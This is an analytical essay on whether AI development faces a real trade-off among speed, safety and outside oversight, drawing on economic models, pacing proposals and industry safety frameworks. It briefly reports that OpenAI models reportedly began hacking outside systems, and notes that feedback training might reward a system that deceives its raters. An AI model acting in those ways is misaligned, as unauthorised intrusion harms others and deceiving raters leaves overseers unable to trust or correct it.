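# Speed, safety and oversight in AI development: a genuine trilemma or a false trade-off?

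## What the three-way trade-off claims and how it could be tested

The people who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence want its development to be fast, because new systems bring profit, military advantage and useful tools. They also want it to be safe, and they want someone other than the developer to be able to check the work and, if necessary, stop it. A familiar claim in AI policy is that anyone who insists on two of these must give up some of the third. Some people accept this as a fact about the technology. Others reject it as an excuse for carelessness or delay. Still others think it holds only under present conditions, such as fierce competition and understaffed regulators, which governments and companies could change.

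In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, were calling for a slower pace, as Open Magazine reported in *AI's Brake War*, while President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that month that industry insiders believed nobody might be able to reconcile the race for supremacy with safety.

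### The three goals and how to measure them

Speed is the rate at which companies develop and release new AI capabilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes invention (developing new methods), innovation (making products from them), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). In the trilemma, speed covers invention and innovation. A hospital that takes three years to start using a diagnostic model slows adoption, but the company that built the model may have released two successors by then. Researchers can measure speed by the yearly gain in scores on a fixed set of tests, the growth in computing power used for training, or the number of weeks between the end of training and public release. These measures can diverge, since a rule that delays the release of every finished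 model by three months may not slow research inside the company.

Safety means a low probability that AI systems cause serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. It is hard to measure because the most important harms are rare or have not happened yet. Counting incidents works for common failures, but ruling out rare ones takes a very large number of trials. Testers who run n independent trials without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure, in conditions that resemble real use. Developers therefore rely on evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to misbehave when it has the chance. According to the Global Governance Institute's *AI's Fast-Forward Button*,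 Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, acknowledged that the field lacks standard evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Without them, two companies can mean different things when they call a model safe.

Oversight is the ability of people outside the development team, such as independent evaluators, regulators and the public, to see what a company is building and to change or stop it. Seeing and stopping need separate measures. Seeing can be measured by which models outsiders may examine, how long before release they get them, and whether they can follow how a model arrives at its answers. Stopping can be measured by whether any outsider has the legal power to delay a release and whether anyone has used it. Evaluators' independence also matters, and Mills describes a trust gap around evaluators with close ties to the industry and a shared pool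 of funders. In the same article, Mills gives two reasons why seeing is becoming harder: recent models reveal less about how they reach their answers, and companies now run thousands of partly autonomous agents, which makes real-time review very difficult.

Careless definitions can settle the dispute before anyone gathers evidence. If an analyst measures oversight by how many months a regulator delays each release, more oversight means slower releases by definition. Defining "safe" as "approved by an outside body" rules out one option in the supposed trilemma, which is to have speed and safety without oversight.

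### Trilemma, pairwise trade-off or bad management

In a strict trilemma, any two of three goals can be achieved together, but never all three. The claim is therefore false if all three can be achieved together or if any pair cannot. In a pairwise trade-off, two of the goals conflict whatever happens to the third. Some shortfalls involve no trade-off, because the process is run so badly that it could improve on all three goals. Suppose an outside evaluator gets a new model two days before launch because nobody at the company scheduled the test. Earlier access would add no time, and the evaluator might catch a fault that would take weeks to repair after launch.

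| Combination | Trilemma | Trade-off between speed and safety only | No trade-off, only bad management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and safe, with oversight | Out of reach | Out of reach | Attainable |
| Fast and safe, without oversight | Attainable | Out of reach | Attainable |
| Fast, with oversight, but unsafe | Attainable | Attainable | Attainable |
| Safe, with oversight, but slow | Attainable | Attainable | Attainable |

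People who argue for the trilemma often point out that no company is at once fast, safe and under real outside control. That observation fits all three columns, because a badly run industry would fall short whether or not the goals conflict. Even proving that the top row is out of reach would not distinguish a trilemma from a pairwise trade-off. The combination that separates them is "fast and safe, without oversight". In a trilemma, a company freed from oversight could become both fast and safe. If speed and safety conflict anyway, a government that loosened oversight to get safe speed would lose the oversight without gaining safe speed.

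Real cases are a matter of degree, so economists use a trade-off frontier, the set of best attainable combinations, where more of one goal requires less of another. Suppose, for illustration, that each goal is scored from 0 to 1 and that in a trilemma the best attainable scores always add up to 2. Full speed and full safety with no oversight lie on that frontier, and so does a score of two-thirds on each goal. An industry that scores one-half on each lies inside the frontier and could improve on all three before reaching a trade-off. If instead only speed and safety conflict, so that their combined score cannot exceed 1, the best total is still 2 (one-half, one-half and full oversight), but cutting oversight to zero does not allow more speed or safety. Because the best total is the same in both cases, researchers testing for a trilemma also have to check how much the other two goals can gain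 when one falls.

The combinations of speed, safety and oversight that developers can achieve also change over time. The Technium's *The Tradeoffs in AI* (2023) argues that AI systems will get better at accuracy, creativity and speed of response over the years, but that one system cannot optimise all three at any given moment. By the same reasoning, a new model that is both more capable and safer than its predecessor does not refute a trade-off. The right comparison is with the model the same company could have built at the same date with less work on safety.

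### A trilemma that economists can derive

The best-known trilemma belongs to international macroeconomics. A country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital across its borders and a monetary policy of its own. This follows from stated assumptions. If capital moves freely and investors demand no extra reward for risk, then

r = w + d

where r is the home interest rate, w the world rate and d the yearly fall in the home currency that investors expect. A fixed exchange rate that investors believe in makes d zero. Then r equals w, and the central bank no longer controls its own interest rate. Say the world rate is 5% and the bank tries to hold 2%. Investors borrow at home and lend abroad, selling the home currency as they go. To defend the fixed rate the bank has to buy that currency with its foreign reserves, and when the reserves run out the fixed rate breaks.

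Dropping any one of the goals removes the contradiction. Eurozone members have a common currency and free capital movement, but they don't set their own interest rates. Britain sets its own rates and lets the pound float. Between 1950 and 1971, the advanced economies kept stable exchange rates and monetary autonomy by using capital controls. Every pair is attainable, so the claim meets both parts of the definition.

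The assumptions yield a definite prediction, which economists have tested. Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor (2004), in *The Trilemma in History*, studied how closely interest rates in different countries moved together over more than 130 years and found that the constraint largely held. Aizenman, Chinn and Ito (2008), in *Assessing the Emerging Global Financial Architecture*, built an index for each goal and found that the weighted sum of the three is constant, as it should be if more of one means less of the others. Ito and Kawai (2012) built their own indexes and found that the scores add up to two. Most governments' policies fall between the extremes, though, because, as the World Economic Forum (2015) notes, commitment to a fixed rate, openness to capital and monetary autonomy all vary by degree.

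Ito and Kawai also asked whether a country whose scores remain away from two is on an unsustainable course that ends in crisis. Thailand in the mid-1990s seemed to have all three goals at once, until it ran out of reserves in 1997 and had to let its currency float. An AI company may likewise look fast, safe and well supervised for several years because the failure that would show otherwise has not happened yet.

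Rey (2015), in *Dilemma not Trilemma*, disputes this trilemma, arguing that a global cycle in credit and asset prices constrains national monetary policy whenever capital moves freely, whether or not the exchange rate floats. If Rey is right, the conflict is between free capital movement and monetary independence, and economists mistook a two-way trade-off for a three-way one. Aizenman and Ito (2020), in *The Political-Economy Trilemma*, tested a looser claim by the economist Dani Rodrik, that countries must choose two of globalisation, national sovereignty and democracy. Using data on 139 countries from 1975 to 2016, they found a linear relationship among all three in developing countries, but only globalisation and sovereignty were linked in industrialised countries. A trade-off can therefore be three-way for one group and only two-way for another.

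The AI claim has no comparable derivation. It would also be hard to test statistically, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and they have done so for only a few years. Another problem, which also affects the economic studies, is that such indexes record the positions governments or companies chose, and some of them may have had better options.

### Where the AI version comes from

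The trade-off between speed, safety and oversight is a common framing, not a formal result attributable to anyone. Its closest published form is the "transformative technology trilemma" in the whitepaper of the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth, Huang and Wang founded to develop new ways of governing powerful technologies. The trilemma's three goals are progress (advancing what technology can do), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). The founders describe three ways of going wrong.

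- Capitalist acceleration gives up safety for progress. Profit-seeking firms push ahead, the public takes part as consumers and investors, and risks multiply, for instance when a start-up uses gene-editing tools on pathogens.
- Authoritarian technocracy gives up participation for safety. It entrusts dangerous technology to a few companies or states and, at the extreme, puts whole populations under surveillance. China's response to Covid is one of the founders' examples.
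- Shared stagnation gives up progress for participation, by means that range from regulation and antitrust to calls for a halt. The price is too little investment in such things as nuclear power and new medicines.

The founders write that rival camps "implicitly or explicitly assume" the trade-offs. They never assert that these are unavoidable, and they propose a fourth path that serves all three goals. Their failure modes also do not fit the strict pattern of two goals out of three. In each, one goal takes priority, another is sacrificed, and the third survives at what they call a "basic" level. Participation also differs from oversight. Under capitalist acceleration, the public participates by buying and investing, yet the founders list a lack of public oversight among its drawbacks. If oversight replaces participation as a goal, that path achieves only one of the three.

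Other writers use "trilemma" for different sets of goals. Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published "The AI Trilemma" in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026. In the podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Mallaby describes the trilemma as American policymakers' three aims of staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. Two of those aims usually call for speed, so it is doubtful that the three are separate goals. His interviewer, Dan Kurtz-Phelan, then restates the trilemma, treating competition with China as part of innovation and adding protection against a national-security catastrophe.

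In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse identifies the three things as governance reach (the practical power to make and enforce rules), technological power and a commitment to human rights. In his account, China lacks the commitment, the United States lacks governance reach and the European Union lacks technological power, so each has at most two of the three. Risse calls this a political condition, not a logical impossibility, and sketches reforms by which each could acquire what it lacks. By the strict test, then, he has described three existing regimes without ruling out a better one. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) uses a different set of three, the ones named in its title.

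Evidence for one of these trilemmas does not support the others. For example, Europe has strict rules and few leading AI companies, which bears on Risse's claim but is poor evidence on whether outside inspection slows a laboratory down.

### The model, the firm and the state

The claim can also be true at one level and false at another. For a single model, the technical question is whether the training that makes it safer also makes it weaker or more expensive, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. *Pick two AI trilemma generality agency alignment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a trilemma of this kind, in which nobody yet knows how to build a system that is general, acts on its own and is aligned, meaning that it can be relied on to do what people want. The Go-playing program AlphaGo acts on its own and sticks to its task, but is not generally intelligent. The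 post presents this as the current state of the art, which research may improve. Oversight is hardly involved at this level, except that a model's design partly determines how much of its reasoning outsiders can follow.

Among competing firms, the trade-off depends on incentives. Even a safety measure that does not make a model less capable may require three weeks of testing, and a rival can use that time. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, which are preparing to go public, need steadily better models to justify their valuations. Mallaby thinks that no lab can now change the outcome by restraining itself, and that progress would continue even if Google shut down its AI work tomorrow.

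By contrast, a state that supervises a whole industry can bind all the domestic competitors at once, so none of them loses its place because of the three weeks of testing. Mallaby concludes that only governments can impose a slowdown, and that the United States and China would probably both have to agree to it. Much also depends on whether the state has the inspectors, access and legal powers it needs. August (2026) argues in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that slowing the race may be impossible, but that oversight without the industry's permission is possible. If that is right, speed and oversight need not conflict at the level of the state.

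Findings at one level do not automatically apply to another. A safety technique that neither slowed development nor weakened the model would remove the trade-off for that model, but firms would still be racing each other. A law that ended the race would not change how much a safety technique slows development or weakens a model.

### The questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters that evidence can settle, at least in part:

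- Does making a model safer cost it ability? A large and stubborn cost would set speed against safety whatever the overseers do.
- Do more capable models turn out safer? If they do, speed may bring some safety with it, unless the safety tests are only measuring capability under another name.
- Does competition make firms cut safety work, and does the pressure ease when the same rules bind everyone?
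- In industries with a long record of outside review, such as medicines, aviation and nuclear power, did stricter review delay products, and did it prevent harm? Cases in which review became faster and harm did not rise would point to bad management and not to a frontier.
- Can outside evaluators keep up with the pace of release? If they fall behind for want of staff and access, governments and companies can supply both. If they would fall behind with any amount of either, speed and oversight are in real conflict.

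## The view that one of the three must give way

People who think the trade-off is genuine start from scarcity. On any given day, an AI company has a fixed number of chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) writes this constraint as i + x + s = 1, where i, x and s are the shares of computing power (compute) that go to serving customers, capability research and safety research. Skilled people are also scarce, and the engineers who can explain a model to an outside evaluator could otherwise be building the next one. The amounts of compute at stake can be large. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest, as one option, that American law reserve 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, with outside auditors checking compliance. That would leave at most 5% for capability research,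 compared with the half that Gan assumes for an unregulated company.

Extra compute cannot make up for all of the lost time either. In Gan's scenario, a company that raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 100% learns only 2.7 times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The figure is an assumption, but a plausible one, since experiments build on earlier results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that safety researchers can study only weaker systems until the most capable ones exist.

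People who accept all this still disagree about which goal should give way.

### Giving up speed

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would give up speed. Lifland (2026) set out the group's argument on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), even if AI systems speed up the safety research. Getting the risk very low would therefore take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. Lifland disagrees on this point with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose pacing plan relies mainly on domestic measures.

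Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem set on racing regardless, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down.

He names two possible agreements. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, one of the plan's advocates, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the other agreement, under which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict large training runs and dangerous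 research but leave today's safe applications in use.

The group's modelling helps explain why it wants something so drastic. Lifland's median estimate is that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain two or three days. None of this time would be gained by cutting oversight, as Lifland supports mandatory outside testing, evaluators with employee-like access and a government power to block dangerous models.

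Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan's own authors see only a 5–20% chance of something like it happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. A long pause would also be hard to sustain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes that both countries would go on installing chips during a pause, so a secret programme begun late would reach the paused frontier faster than one begun early. In his example, a follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start, but only 5.7 months two years in. Once that time drops below 6.9 months, in month 19, deterring a breakout takes more monitoring than cooperation is worth to both countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, but the pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years. Gan's numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a long pause would need much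 cheaper monitoring, faster responses to cheating or some limit on the growth of compute.

### Giving up formal oversight

Others would keep the speed and give up formal oversight, meaning an outsider's legal power to delay or stop a release. Federal policy in the United States has leaned this way. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made American dominance in AI the aim of policy, and his administration called its AI Action Plan of that July *Winning the Race*. The plan told agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, although it also backed better methods of evaluation. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for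 safety.

The case for this position rests partly on competition with China. A country that slows down alone may hand the lead to a rival with weaker safeguards, and so lose both speed and safety. Lifland and colleagues answer that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. Gan's model of the two countries includes this effect, and in it a follower six months behind, which at first draws 81% of its progress from the leader, takes a year to catch a leader that stops completely. The leader could therefore pause briefly without losing the lead. But in the same model, two domestic rules, a monthly cap on risk and a ban on using the newest models for research, lower the leading country's risk of catastrophe and raise the world's, because they slow the leader late, when systems are highly capable and the follower can catch up. So the argument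 from China is a good one against some kinds of unilateral slowdown, but weaker against a brief pause.

Delay also harms people. Bostrom observes that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might help cure, and faster growth would raise living standards in the meantime.

Advocates of speed also distrust regulators, citing the drug lag, the delay in patients' access to new medicines that critics blame on approval rules. Bostrom, who does not present his work as policy advice, says that badly designed rules could slow useful products without reducing the serious dangers, and that a temporary pause could become permanent. Some of their opponents concede part of this. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal regime would cap the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1% a month, but admit that assessing that risk is subjective, which leaves room for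 government malice or incompetence.

Few of these advocates say that they are giving up safety. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the signing of the accord that "Trust and innovation are not in conflict." They think companies can be fast and safe without outside control, a combination that a strict trilemma allows, but this works only if companies act on their own warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outsider with the power to intervene might have acted on those warnings.

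### What growth is worth in risk

Economists have tried to put a price on the exchange. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should go on using AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. The working-paper version, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the calculation. If society runs the AI for T years, consumption per person grows by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk of extinction. To get the highest expected welfare, society should continue until

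v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, which makes v about 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

How rich that is depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Set today's consumption at 1. If γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln c and reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. Utility in this second case is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would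 improve life by only a sixth, too little to justify much risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ drops to 5, below today's value of life, and society should stop at once in both cases.

In the second version, Jones treats extinction as a single gamble and calculates the largest risk worth taking. He also allows for the possibility that AI halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year.

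| Curvature (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone with γ at 2 or more, longer lives justify far more risk than any amount of money, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does and can be weighed directly against the chance of dying. The case for speed is much stronger if it rests on cures than on growth.

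Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up". A more serious limit for this question is that the model contains no safety research and no overseers. Since δ is fixed, society can reduce the total danger only by using less AI. The conflict between speed and safety is therefore an assumption of the model, which measures the trade-off but does not show that it exists. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while investment in safety brings the risk down. Houlden (2024) extended the model in that direction in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pauses are optimal after all.

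### When to launch

Bostrom treats safety progress as central. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He supposes that medicine developed with superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x then lengthens expected life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

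A launch can usually be delayed rather than made now or never, though, and waiting makes sense while safety work is reducing the danger quickly enough. Leaving aside discounting and quality of life, Bostrom's assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about m/(m + r), where m is the yearly death rate before launch and r is the proportional rate at which safety work cuts the risk. With a starting risk of 50% and a death rate of 2.5%, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, at a risk near 20%. If the risk halves every year, it is after just under four years, at about 3.5%. If progress is only 2% a year, the formula implies an immediate launch, because people would die faster than the risk fell. Bostrom finds the same pattern, with the longest waits when progress is moderate to slow. When the risk is extremely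 high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

In Bostrom's fuller version, safety research speeds up sharply once the real system exists and then slows again. For many settings, it is best to reach that point quickly and pause there for months or a few years. The AI Futures Project would pause now. Much of the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from today's weaker systems. Bostrom's pause also requires someone able to impose it when the commercial and military prizes are largest. He says that safety tests have value only if decision-makers let the results affect deployment, which is an argument for oversight, though he does not present it as one.

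The mathematician Olle Häggström objects, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), that Bostrom leaves out future generations, most of what living people want, and their consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom replied to similar criticism on the forum LessWrong, under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he does not endorse his paper's perspective as the whole truth and that governments mostly serve people already alive. One commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right. Under Bostrom's inequality, a 97% chance that everybody dies is as acceptable as a procedure certain to kill 97% of people, but many people who would accept neither would still think the first was worse.

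Whether counting future people favours delay depends, however, on how much AI reduces mortality. When Jones gives the future more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption possible, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect mortality. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

### Does scarcity rule out an acceptable mix?

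Scarcity implies that there is a trade-off frontier, but both camps need a stronger claim. Suppose that acceptable safety takes at least a share *a* of a company's resources, adequate oversight a share *b* and competitive speed a share *c*. One of the three has to fall short only if *a* + *b* + *c* is greater than 1, and the fact that resources are limited does not establish whether it is.

Gan's paper on ceilings and deadlines comes closest to such a calculation. It covers the last stretch of development, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Following the AI Futures Project's judgements, he assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then supposes that a regulator promises to keep the danger across three leading companies from ever exceeding about 5% a month, and to delay no stage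 of development by more than 12 months.

Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for that ceiling. At the assumed productivity of safety research, removing the excess would take at least 17.2 months even with every chip devoted to it, and the regulator has 30 months. The promises are certain to conflict only if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes. He also constructs a policy that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as he assumes. Under this policy, the company does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development path. Because compute doubles every six months, an eighth of its chips can then do the capability research that would have taken half of them a year earlier. At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

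The claim that speed, safety or oversight must give way leaves out the compute that companies use to serve customers, which they can redirect. One rule in Gan's comparison moves chips from customers to safety research without delaying development. The loss falls mainly on customers, who go without 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two.

With γ at 2, a risk of 8% is above what Jones's model allows for growth alone but well below what it allows if AI also halves the death rate. Lifland would presumably call it far too high. Making the ceiling ten times lower adds only about 10 months to the minimum learning time, raising it from 17 months to 27, while making safety research ten times less productive raises it to more than 14 years. The claim that very low risk needs many years therefore depends largely on how productive safety research is, which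 Gan notes nobody has measured.

Gan's model does not account for the time oversight takes. He assumes that companies follow the rule and that third parties can assess the monthly danger, whereas Lifland expects contested judgement calls, given the present state of risk assessment. If assessments took six months in total and both development and safety research stopped during them, the lowest productivity at which the two promises could be compatible would rise from 0.57 to 0.72 times the value Gan assumes. If safety research continued during the assessments, this minimum would stay at 0.57.

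## The view that the trade-off is false

Calculations like Gan's count only the chips and time that safety work uses. People who think the trade-off is false argue that safety work also has benefits, such as a better product, stronger recruits, more willing customers or decisions that the public accepts. If these benefits are large enough, a company that does more safety work can end up ahead of one that does less.

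### Safety methods that improve the product

Researchers usually assume that the alignment tax is zero at best. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay published online in 2024, argues that the tax can fall below zero because some safety work makes a system more capable.

Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, and often fails to answer a question or follow an instruction. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. RLHF made models less toxic and far more useful. According to the essay, every leading lab adopted it, including some that hardly seem to care about alignment, because a company without it could not compete.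 The essay also quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers found that their alignment training improved large models but made those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) less capable.

This example is weak evidence about safety methods in general, because companies adopt the ones that benefit them commercially. If they ignore the rest, the methods in use will seem to involve no trade-off, even if other methods do. The essay's comparison also makes RLHF look better than it should. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4 with the same model without RLHF, but the relevant comparison is with a model whose raters rewarded helpfulness and ignored harm. One commenter doubted that such a model would be any less capable and thought it might be more so, since users often complain about refusals. If so, the gain comes from training for helpfulness, and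 the training that prevents harm still involves a trade-off.

RLHF may also miss the most serious dangers. It discourages behaviour that raters can recognise as bad, so a system that deceived them could score well. Another commenter argued that the method hides the failures researchers need to see. The essayists agreed that RLHF is far from perfect and probably won't scale to much more powerful systems, but replied that without any such technique, today's models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. Preventing this is a real benefit, but it concerns misuse of present models and is little evidence of what developers would have to give up to control more capable ones.

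A third commenter pointed out that even if alignment research makes AI more useful on average, the easiest powerful system to build may still be dangerous. The essayists accepted this point, which limits their argument considerably, because a company in a hurry will build whatever is easiest even if safety research has useful by-products.

### Companies that copy each other's safeguards

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks that competition can push companies towards safety, which he calls a race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and once a few have, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.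 Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, which tied stricter safeguards to specified levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Governments added to the reputational pressure on companies, and 16 promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one and report that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

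Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A company pulls others upward more strongly when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR attributes much of the acceleration to help from AI itself, so the figure does not measure how much Anthropic's lead has sped up its rivals.

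The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the strategy makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as better safeguards. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that this is not worthwhile if even the best safeguards are "woefully inadequate", as he believes they are. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place, though with less force. This weakens the case for leading but not the case for setting an example.

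Companies can also copy each other's retreats from safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments, although they welcome Anthropic's new promise to match a rival's more effective safeguards where the cost is comparable. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies, including Anthropic, indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Under such a rule, a careless rival makes it easier to justify releasing a dangerous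 model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and all reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

The record so far suggests that reputation spreads practices that outsiders can see and that a company can adopt with fairly little sacrifice, such as published frameworks and filters for questions about biological weapons. It has not made any company willing to stop while its rivals continue.

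### Rules that create trust

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but rejects the idea that the industry should police itself. He argues that regulation shapes those incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. Supporters of regulation often go further, claiming that clear rules help the industry grow. A hospital, for example, cannot inspect an AI model itself. If it cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, it has no reason to pay more for the safe one and may buy neither. An enforced standard lets it buy with more confidence, and stable rules let developers plan. Oversight would then increase sales, and the revenue could pay for faster development.

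Economists call a more general form of this argument the Porter hypothesis. In 1991, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed that strict but well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive by leading them to find better ways of working. The weak form of the hypothesis is only that such rules cause innovation. The strong form adds that the innovation earns or saves a company more than compliance costs it. If an AI company spends $10 million to meet a testing rule and in doing so develops tools worth $4 million to it, the weak form is true in that case but the strong form is false.

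The weak and strong forms need different evidence. To confirm the weak form, researchers would have to find that research spending, patents or new safety techniques rose more among regulated companies than among similar companies outside the rule. To confirm the strong form, they would have to compare profits or productivity after all compliance costs. That comparison must include companies that closed or never opened because of the rule, since studying only the survivors would make almost any regulation look profitable. Rising sales alone would prove little in a market that was growing anyway.

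Critics of the strong form ask why companies that want profit would need a law to make them pursue it. Managers do overlook opportunities, but it is hard to believe they do so reliably enough for regulators to know better. The argument about trust is a better reply to the critics, because a careful company may be unable to prove that its product is safer, and no single company can create a standard that buyers accept across the market. This justifies audits and disclosure, which give buyers information they lack, but not every rule that delays a product.

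Even if trust increases sales, it speeds up adoption, not necessarily development. More revenue may pay for more research, but that claim needs its own evidence.

People may also adopt AI without trusting the companies behind it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on surveys around the world, found that people trust the tools but distrust the companies. It is also unclear whether strict rules have made European AI safer. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral, Europe's top AI company, last on safety, although the European Union leads in regulating AI. But this is weak evidence, because Mistral is only one company and the EU's rules also cover American companies that sell there, so its rivals are not an unregulated comparison group. Industries that have been regulated for decades offer better tests.

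### Public input as a fourth path

The Collective Intelligence Project, whose trilemma sets progress, participation and safety against one another, blames poor institutions for much of the conflict. Its proposed fourth path is to develop cheaper and better ways of finding out what large groups of people want from a technology, and to create companies that can act on the answers, such as a "CI corporation" that would cap investors' returns. The whitepaper accepts that some trade-offs will remain, and proposes settling them by looking at outcomes and public preferences. It therefore claims that better institutions can make it possible to have more of all three goals at once, which is more modest than claiming that there is no trade-off.

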